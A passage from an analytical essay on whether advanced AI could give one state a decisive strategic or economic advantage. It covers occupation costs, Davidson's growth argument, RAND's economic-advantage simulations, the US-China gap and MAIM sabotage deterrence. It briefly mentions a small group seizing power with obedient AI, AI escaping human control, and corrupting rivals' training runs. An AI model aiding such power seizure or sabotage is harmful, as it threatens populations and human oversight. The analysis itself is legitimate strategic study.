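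Official forecasts of the cost of the Iraq war were far too low. In late 2002 Mitchell Daniels, the White House budget director, expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. In a 2014 report for the Congressional Research Service, Amy Belasco counted $815 billion in war funding for Iraq up to that year, more than thirteen times Daniels's upper figure.

Academic estimates are higher because they include more costs. Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes (2008), in *The Three Trillion Dollar War*, added the future care of veterans, interest on the money borrowed and wider economic damage, including a small part of the rise in oil prices. Neta Crawford (2023), in *Blood and Treasure*, written for Brown University's Costs of War project, included the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

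| Estimate | What it counts | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Daniels, 2002 | Forecast for the war | $50–60 billion |
| Belasco, 2014 | War funding up to 2014 | $815 billion |
| Stiglitz and Bilmes, 2008 | Also veterans' care, interest and wider economic damage | $3 trillion |
| Crawford, 2023 | Iraq and Syria up to 2023, and veterans' care up to 2050 | $2.9 trillion |

The oil prices are the most debatable item, because growing demand in Asia would have raised them anyway. But even Belasco's narrow figure shows that the forecast left out the aftermath. None of these sums includes deaths among the local population. Crawford estimates that the wars in Iraq and Syria killed between 550,000 and 580,000 people.

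The United States made its task harder when it dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay. It also had too few troops to replace them. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, James Quinlivan (1995) found that difficult earlier attempts to restore order had needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Iraq's 25 million people would have required about 500,000, but the United States never had more than about 170,000 troops there.

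Quinlivan's ratio, which is only a rule of thumb, implies an occupying force of 28 million for a country of 1.4 billion people. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty.

The Iraq war does not refute Liberman's argument. The United States spent about $60 billion on rebuilding the country and let Iraq keep its oil revenue, so it was not trying to extract wealth and was not ruthless in his sense. The war is better evidence of what a victor has to commit when it wants to leave behind a friendly, self-governing country, as most democratic governments say they do.

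### When other states combine against the victor

An occupation can be profitable and still ruin the occupier if it alarms other countries. Japan made money from parts of its empire, but its expansion led to a war with the United States in which it lost the whole empire. Soviet control of Eastern Europe helped bring about NATO and an arms race that lasted forty years.

Political scientists call it balancing when states ally against a powerful or threatening state. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to join the weaker side because the stronger side endangers them. Stephen Walt replied in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats, which depend not only on a state's power but also on how close it is, what weapons it has and what it seems to intend. Walt's version better explains why most of Western Europe allied with the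 United States after 1945, even though it was the strongest country in the world.

Rivals have to balance against a leader early. For example, a leader with a strength of 40 can beat any one of four rivals with 20 each, but together they have 80. Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much as a willing ally. On that assumption, the leader has 50 against 60 after its first conquest and 60 against 40 after its second, when the remaining two rivals can no longer stop it. Even if it gained nothing from its conquests, it would have 40 against 40 after the second. An economically worthless conquest can make strategic sense because it removes a member of the opposing coalition.

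The coalition does not always form in time. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues studied eight international systems from more than 2,000 years of history and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. The state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another and unified China in 221 BC, partly because it kept them divided.

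A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from a military coalition, but it might still need things that force cannot easily supply. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) describes how states that could not oppose American power directly tried to obstruct it by other means. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States had to do without a northern front. Allies that control essential parts of the chip supply chain could also refuse to cooperate.

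### Accepting limits to make the gains last

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks that wise victors try to prevent this reaction. In *After Victory* (2001), he compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. To build that order, it agrees to rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power, and in return the weaker states cooperate rather than resist.

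The winner benefits because it spends less on enforcement. It can expect its lead to shrink as others recover, but institutions it designs while strong may continue to favour it. In the notation above, the victor accepts a lower *s* in exchange for a lower *K* and many more years of gains. A victor that takes 30 a year and spends 15 on control gains 150 over ten years. One that takes 10 and spends 2 gains only 8 a year, but gains 160 in total if the arrangement lasts twenty years.

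The American settlement after 1945 is Ikenberry's best case. The United States helped to rebuild Western Europe and Japan and tied itself to NATO and the International Monetary Fund. Its share of the world economy fell as the others recovered, yet the institutions survived and its allies mostly stayed. He argues that democracies can make such bargains more easily because outsiders can watch and influence their debates. However, fear of the Soviet Union also kept the allies together, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the institutions. The United States also invaded Iraq without the approval of the UN Security Council, so institutional limits did not stop it when its leaders cared enough.

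Ikenberry's reasoning is less reassuring when the victor expects to keep its lead. Such a victor has no need to protect itself against decline, and if it has an OSA, weaker states cannot punish it for breaking its promises. It might choose restraint for moral reasons, but it would have weaker selfish reasons to do so than the United States had in 1945.

### Which costs AI might change

Nobody has governed a conquered country with advanced AI, so claims about how it would go rest on other evidence. The most plausible claim is that *K* would fall. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff for 16 million people, one for every 180, and still could not listen to most conversations. AI that can transcribe, translate and search recordings removes most of the work of listening. Liberman argued in the 1990s that cameras and computerised records help the police more than the resistance.

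In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Unlike a government policing its own citizens, a foreign occupier would not start with a loyal police force or decades of records, so the result may not fully apply. Someone or something also still has to arrest the people surveillance finds, and the cost of an occupation would depend heavily on whether robots could do that.

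Automated labour might also make the conquered population less valuable to the victor. Suppose that workers contribute 60 of the territory's output of 100, and land, minerals and machines contribute the other 40. If the victor's own machines could do the same work for a tenth of the price, the workers' contribution would be worth only 6 to the victor, and the whole territory 46. Suppose also that AI cuts the cost of control from 5 to 1. With the other figures as before, the victor's yearly gain still falls from 15 to about 8, because the loss in the territory's value outweighs the saving on control. These numbers are invented, and a territory rich in minerals would lose much less of its value.

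This prospect is grim for the occupied population. Under Liberman's logic, an occupier feeds people because it wants them to work, and they can hurt it by striking. Both protections weaken when the occupier does not need their labour. Hitler's treatment of the Slavic countries is a warning, because he wanted their land without their people. Wilson Quarterly notes that Germany exploited these countries more ruthlessly than it did France and planned to eradicate them.

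AI could also weaken Brooks's argument by supplying the knowledge of engineers who had fled, which would make a captured chip plant easier to run. But a state with AI that good could probably build its own plants, so capturing one would mainly save time.

A victor with narrow aims could avoid most of these costs. If it wanted only to stop a rival from building advanced AI, it might need to monitor only large data centres and chip factories, leaving everything else to the local government. In the 1990s, international inspections and sanctions effectively ended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes at far less cost than an occupation. The United States invaded anyway, partly because it did not believe the inspections and sanctions had worked. AI might make inspection more reliable, but a victor would still have to trust its inspectors when they found nothing.

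A state can also buy what it might otherwise conquer. Brooks points out that the United States could easily conquer Canada but has no reason to, because American companies already own much of what is worth having there. In 1989 they controlled about a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. A country that AI had made vastly richer than its neighbours could afford to buy many mines instead of seizing them.

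## Dominance through economic growth instead of force

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until its economy was far larger than all the others combined. He thinks the country might gain a DSA in Bostrom's sense this way, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It would then avoid many of the costs that separate a DSA from an OSA. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

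### How a small lead could become a large one

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, one that starts 25 per cent larger stays 25 per cent larger. Davidson expects AGI to change this. At present a country can spend extra output on more machines, but it can't quickly buy a larger workforce. Once AI and robots can do all the work, extra output can quickly buy more workers too, who produce more output, and research makes each worker more productive. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

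He illustrates the idea with an economy whose growth is proportional to the square of its output. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant,

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*².

An economy twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. Starting from *Y*₀, its output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose *k* is 1, the leader starts at 1 and the follower starts at 0.8.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same exponential rate |
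|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 1.25 |

At time 1 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits.

The follower in this example always reaches a given output 0.25 units of time after the leader. For instance, the leader reaches 10 at time 0.9 and the follower at 1.15. The leader grows more and more during that delay. Davidson gives a similar example in years. If one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach the point where output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

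### Trade and the need for a majority

The example treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade grow together, so a large trading bloc can outgrow a smaller one even if the smaller one contains the largest single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another and had equally good AI, their bloc would start three times as large as the American economy and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

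Davidson thinks the United States could achieve economic dominance by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and reached only 8 per cent. An alliance would need a much smaller relative increase, since on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output.

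No country makes everything it needs, however. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would then have the same share of a much smaller total, and could still outgrow the others. It might also negotiate better terms because it could survive without trade, or it could reduce its trade gradually.

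Members of an alliance would have the same worry as Bostrom's conspirators, since some members could later outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument, which does not depend on superexponential growth, is that a temporary lead in technology might be enough for a country to capture most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so the country would have vastly more than everyone else on the planet.

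It is unclear whether the leader's share of the solar system's resources would exceed its share of world output. A country with 60 per cent of world output might build 60 per cent of the solar collectors, which would leave its share unchanged. It would do better if the first to arrive could keep others out. Even without that advantage, it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 per cent of world output through better technology. Other countries will eventually catch up once technology stops improving. But if the leader has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, they will remain far poorer even with the same technology.

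Dominance through economic growth is less peaceful than it appears, because a country that shut everyone else out of the solar system would probably have to enforce its claims, and its rivals would have good reason to resist before it succeeded.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma builds a formal model of when an early lead fades and when it compounds. Sytsma uses the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's gap until the follower cannot contest the lead.

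The model compares two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks these gaps between them:

- technology, or how capable each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy
- hardware, such as the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI
- in some versions, other capital, such as factories

Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it.

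Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap, both measured so that zero means the blocs are equal. In the simplest case, once the leader's initial head start is over,

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* − *bz*.

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would close on its own, β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. The gaps close only if

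*a* + *b* > 0 and *ab* > βρ.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, *ab* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though each gap would close on its own. In an intelligence explosion, a bigger lead in AI makes the lead grow faster, so *a* is negative. The second condition then fails and the gaps widen, as long as *b* is positive and the feedback between technology and deployment does not work in reverse.

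Sytsma examines four cases, which differ in whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The condition above applies, and a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in income | A shortage holds the leader back unless its extra income buys hardware fast enough |
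| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

A hardware shortage can therefore help either side. The outcome depends partly on *c*, the rate at which the hardware gap closes on its own, and μ, how strongly extra income increases hardware investment. If capital adjusts quickly, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes *a*(*c* − μ) > βμ. With *a* and *c* at 0.2 and β at 0.3, the lead fades if μ is 0.01 (0.038 > 0.003) but grows if μ is 0.1 (0.02 < 0.03). Sytsma associates the higher value of μ with a wartime effort that puts about a tenth of GDP into AI infrastructure.

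### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different settings. Each run covered twenty years and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about 21 per cent of runs the two blocs converged. In another 28 per cent they diverged slowly, with the leader on average only 30 per cent richer than the follower after twenty years. In the remaining 2,024 runs, or 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

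Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion, and in these the leader took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. In 80 others, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in two by the feedback between deployment and technology alone. These 82 runs generally took longer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

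The percentages depend heavily on the settings Sytsma allowed, so they are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present the results as a forecast. Sytsma drew the value that controls whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress evenly from a range, five-eighths of which produces an intelligence explosion, so roughly 2,500 runs had one built in. Just over three-quarters of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The simulations are therefore good evidence that an intelligence explosion would matter enormously in such a model, but they are not evidence of how likely one is.

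Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the twenty years.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
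|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting sooner helped most against an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. The follower might do worse in practice, because denial works only if the follower or its allies control something the leader needs, and a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may not.

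The model makes the strong assumptions that AI can replace human workers perfectly and stays under its operators' control, that each bloc makes a single good, that the blocs do not explicitly trade goods, and that nobody forms new alliances. Sytsma shows that a DEA remains possible if AI replaces workers only imperfectly. A more doubtful assumption is that the strength of each feedback never changes. Followers might catch up faster the further behind they fell, since they would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap could then stop growing at some very large size.

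### Can followers copy fast enough?

In RAND's model, *a* partly represents how quickly the follower copies the leader's technology. Davidson considers copying the best objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

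The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. American AI could do the thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American company might profit by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in a German factory. Those robots would then build the next generation there.

Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

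A single company would find it easier to coordinate, but it would start much smaller. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. He considers this possible but unlikely, partly because the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene.

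Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already given a reason to expect followers to fall behind even if some secrets got out. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first bomb four years after the United States. If the leader were advancing ten times as fast as usual, a four-year delay would leave the follower behind by 40 years of progress at the usual pace. Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year lead would have let an industrial power take over the world, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough in this faster future.

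*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that Kokotajlo's earlier argument confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is about a year ahead if its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. If they start to discover 1,000 a year, the same secrets keep it ahead for only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the project must build up secrets ten times as fast, which it can do only if it makes much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo suggested that one company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start might still gain a DSA.

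His point about human speed still holds after this correction, but it depends on who does the copying. Human engineers might need a year to understand a robot designed by a superintelligence, and the robot would be obsolete by then. A follower could copy much faster if its AI were nearly as good as the leader's, or if it could rent the leader's AI and use it to copy the leader's products. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore most convincing for a leader that keeps its best AI to itself, which is the kind of effort Davidson thinks is necessary.

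### The present gap between the United States and China

So far, the United States has kept a lead over China in AI but has not pulled away. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the field's progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current gap at six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

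A gap in test scores is harder to interpret than a lead in months, which can be compared with how fast an economy grows. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published in a state-owned newspaper, reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind in performance, the smallest difference on record. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

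China keeps up partly by learning from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers (CNAS, 2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk itself estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data, published research and other means.

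Other writers think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it helps but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that its effect has been very mixed for the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because a follower still has to spend months on a new training run. This is compatible with a gap of only seven months, since copying may shorten a lead without ending it.

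American companies have begun the kind of effort Davidson describes. Anthropic has urged the government to tighten export controls and disrupt distillation, though it also has a commercial interest in holding back competitors. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The next year or two should therefore be a better test of how much China depends on copying.

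In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks that neither country is likely to break away, because Chinese developers are only months behind and spend far less. That is a reasonable reading of the record so far, but the importance of a seven-month lead depends on how fast the economy grows. If China's output followed the same path as America's seven months later, the American economy would be less than 2 per cent larger than China's at 3 per cent annual growth, 50 per cent larger if output doubled every year, and 128 times as large if it doubled every month. No single number of months could be the right lead for all of these growth rates. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

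A lead in AI models may also not become a lead in output. China has an enormous manufacturing industry, and could perhaps build robots more quickly even with slightly worse AI. Davidson thinks that if China took the lead in AI, its share of world output might rise above half, especially if developing superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

### Is growth a cheap way to win?

Outgrowing a rival spares a country the casualties of war, but to stop its technology from spreading, the leader has to give up profitable sales, and it may lose imports if other countries retaliate. This loss of trade would resemble the loss in wartime, except that the leader would choose it. If output fell to a third of its previous level, as in Davidson's example, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would need 37 years to recover, while one that doubled every year would need about 19 months.

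Growth fast enough to make the leader dominant would therefore also make the sacrifice brief. But the leader might cut itself off and then grow more slowly than it expected, which would leave it and its allies poorer without making it dominant. Davidson adds that many Americans would object to excluding other democracies in order to dominate them.

The lead also grows slowly at first. In the example of growth proportional to the square of output, the follower still produces two-thirds as much as the leader at time 0.5. Rivals would have time to foresee the leader's dominance and might attack before the gap became large. The leader would need strong defences throughout this period, which would take resources away from investment in growth.

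A huge economy does not automatically give a country power over others. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, when China's economy was, by the usual estimates, several times the size of Britain's. The American economy is now roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States still cannot make North Korea disarm. Sytsma states that a DEA does not imply the ability to coerce anyone.

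An extreme lead in output could pay for military superiority. A leader with 100 times its rival's output could match all of it by spending 1 per cent of its own. It could afford the kind of missile defences that Pimpale describes, which might give it a DSA and eventually an OSA. But it would have to build them first, and it still could not be sure that it had found every hidden weapon.

The leader could also offer to pay its rival to disarm. If the leader's output were 100 and the rival's were 1, the leader could double the rival's income for 1 per cent of its own. But the rival would have to trust the leader to keep paying after the rival had lost the means to retaliate.

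## How rivals respond to a coming decisive advantage

Seeking a decisive advantage can harm a state long before it has one. A rival that sees the advantage coming, and expects to lose its independence, may sabotage the leader's AI projects, build more weapons or go to war. Under Powell's condition, a large enough coming shift in power can make fighting now better for the rival than any peace it could get later. The harm from these reactions counts against seeking an advantage, even if the leader never uses it.

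### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, rivals have a reason to disable a leader's project before it is finished, because the leader could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligence, and the AI would threaten everyone if it did not.

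Sabotage could begin quietly and escalate. Spies might read the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. The victim might not notice, because the results of large training runs are hard to predict. More drastic steps include open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

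Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leader could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the facility would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore describe MAIM as the situation states are already in, which needs no treaty to create it. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

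MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because it threatens to make the leader's project fail. Only the threats against unrelated targets are deterrence by punishment. A leader could protect its project by hiding its chips or spreading its training across many sites, but rivals could still attack those other targets.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

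| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that if the United States alone has superintelligence, China's government will fall or the country will cease to be a great power | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks succeed in delaying American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Two out of every five successful sabotage campaigns would therefore leave the two countries in a continuing confrontation, though not necessarily a world war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres.

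The first premise could fail because influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. The second could fail because China fears retaliation or expects to keep up by copying. China would also have no clear moment to attack, because the United States could expand its computing power in small steps. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

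As for the third premise, Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining a DSA, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, because it did little after many of its past "final warnings".

These estimates are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would change the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would change it to 15 per cent.

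### Would a rival really attack?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. And if each side constantly watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, a misreading could start a war that nobody wanted, a danger the RAND critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

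AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the paper proposing MAIM acknowledges. This is a serious problem because MAIM depends on timing. A rival that attacks too early may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway, and if it waits too long, the leader may already be able to stop the attack.

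Having to hit hundreds of targets is a strong objection to missile strikes but a weaker one to covert sabotage, because a hacker could corrupt one important training run without destroying an industry. It is much less clear that such attacks could cause the six-month delay that Delaney's second premise requires.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. MAIM emphasises the opposite danger. One plausible reason for their conclusion is that a state with a monopoly already knows what AGI can do and may have new weapons, whereas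 a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong opponent over a technology nobody had yet seen.

Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter says this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how much AI could change the world helps leaders prepare, but it also gives them a reason to attack a rival that is about to build powerful AI.

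Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also make existing disputes more dangerous, especially the one over Taiwan.

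### Should the leader's costs reassure its rival?

Delaney's point that the United States might have a DSA without an OSA could reassure China. If Chinese leaders believed that disempowering them would do the United States more harm than good, they would have less reason to attack first.

The leader's cost of winning is likely to fall as its lead grows. Better missile defences would reduce the danger from surviving warheads. A leader that produced most of the world's output would need trade with China less. Diverting resources to a war might cost more for a while, because the war would interrupt a boom, but this cost would also fall once growth slowed.

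Suppose that disempowering China is worth 10 to the United States, and that doing so would cost 40 when the United States first gains a DSA, with the cost halving every year after that. Attacking becomes worthwhile for the United States after two years, when the cost drops below 10. The current cost of 40 would therefore be little comfort to a Chinese government deciding whether to attack today, which would need to know how far the cost will fall before China can catch up.

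A leader might also attack early to prevent a later challenge. In a note to the article, Delaney concedes that in the short term nobody could threaten the core interests of a United States with a DSA, but says the country might still partly disempower China to stop it from becoming dangerous after catching up. In the example, if American leaders see a 20 per cent chance that China will one day inflict a loss of 100 on them, removing that danger raises the value of attacking by 20, to 30. The United States would then attack after about five months instead of two years.

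The two objections vary in strength from case to case. A leader that expects to stay ahead permanently has little need to prevent a later challenge, and one whose lead is fading may not have time to bring its costs down. The rival is in most danger when the leader expects its lead to be temporary but can already use it at low cost. Burdette and Demelash's finding should also make rivals worry about this kind of monopoly.

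### How a rival can raise the price

A rival that cannot stop the leader from gaining a DSA may still be able to stop it from gaining an OSA. It can build more nuclear weapons and hide them better, so that some are likely to survive a first strike. It can protect its power grid and computer networks, and prepare cyberattacks and other ways to retaliate. It can also try to remain the only supplier of something the leader needs.

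Mazarr recommends a strategy of this kind for the United States, though China could use it too. It combines promises not to attack the other side's AI, good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, most importantly, resilience. A country would disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and keep so many ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined it.

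In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

This approach has an important advantage over sabotage, because the weaker state does not have to detect the decisive moment or start a conflict. Its preparations work whenever the leader attacks. They also leave the leader free to grow rich, so the leader has less reason to fight over them.

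But retaliation protects a country only against deliberate attack. It would not stop China from becoming a minor power as the American economy outgrew it, which is one of the outcomes in Delaney's first premise. It also would not deter an AI that had escaped human control and had no cities to lose. A rival that feared an accident in the leader's laboratory would still have a reason for sabotage.

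Some ways of making victory more damaging to the winner are also dangerous in themselves, such as automating nuclear launch decisions, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Mazarr's case for resilience assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone a sudden advantage in every field. In a fast intelligence explosion, the weaker state might not have time to disperse or harden anything.

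### How a leader could make restraint credible

The leader may prefer reassuring its rival to facing sabotage or war. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They think this restraint would be in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war against a major power would be very damaging to it even if it would probably win.

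They identify two problems with any such promise. A penalty that seems enormous today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and more powerful. A country's intentions may also change, especially if it sees a chance to dominate.

Their simplest model shows how large the penalty would have to be. A state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sets a penalty *m* that it will pay if it tramples the rival. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the state gains its DSA and chooses whether to use it. If trampling is worth *V*ᴅ to an aggressive state, that state will hold back only if

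*m* ≥ *V*ᴅ.

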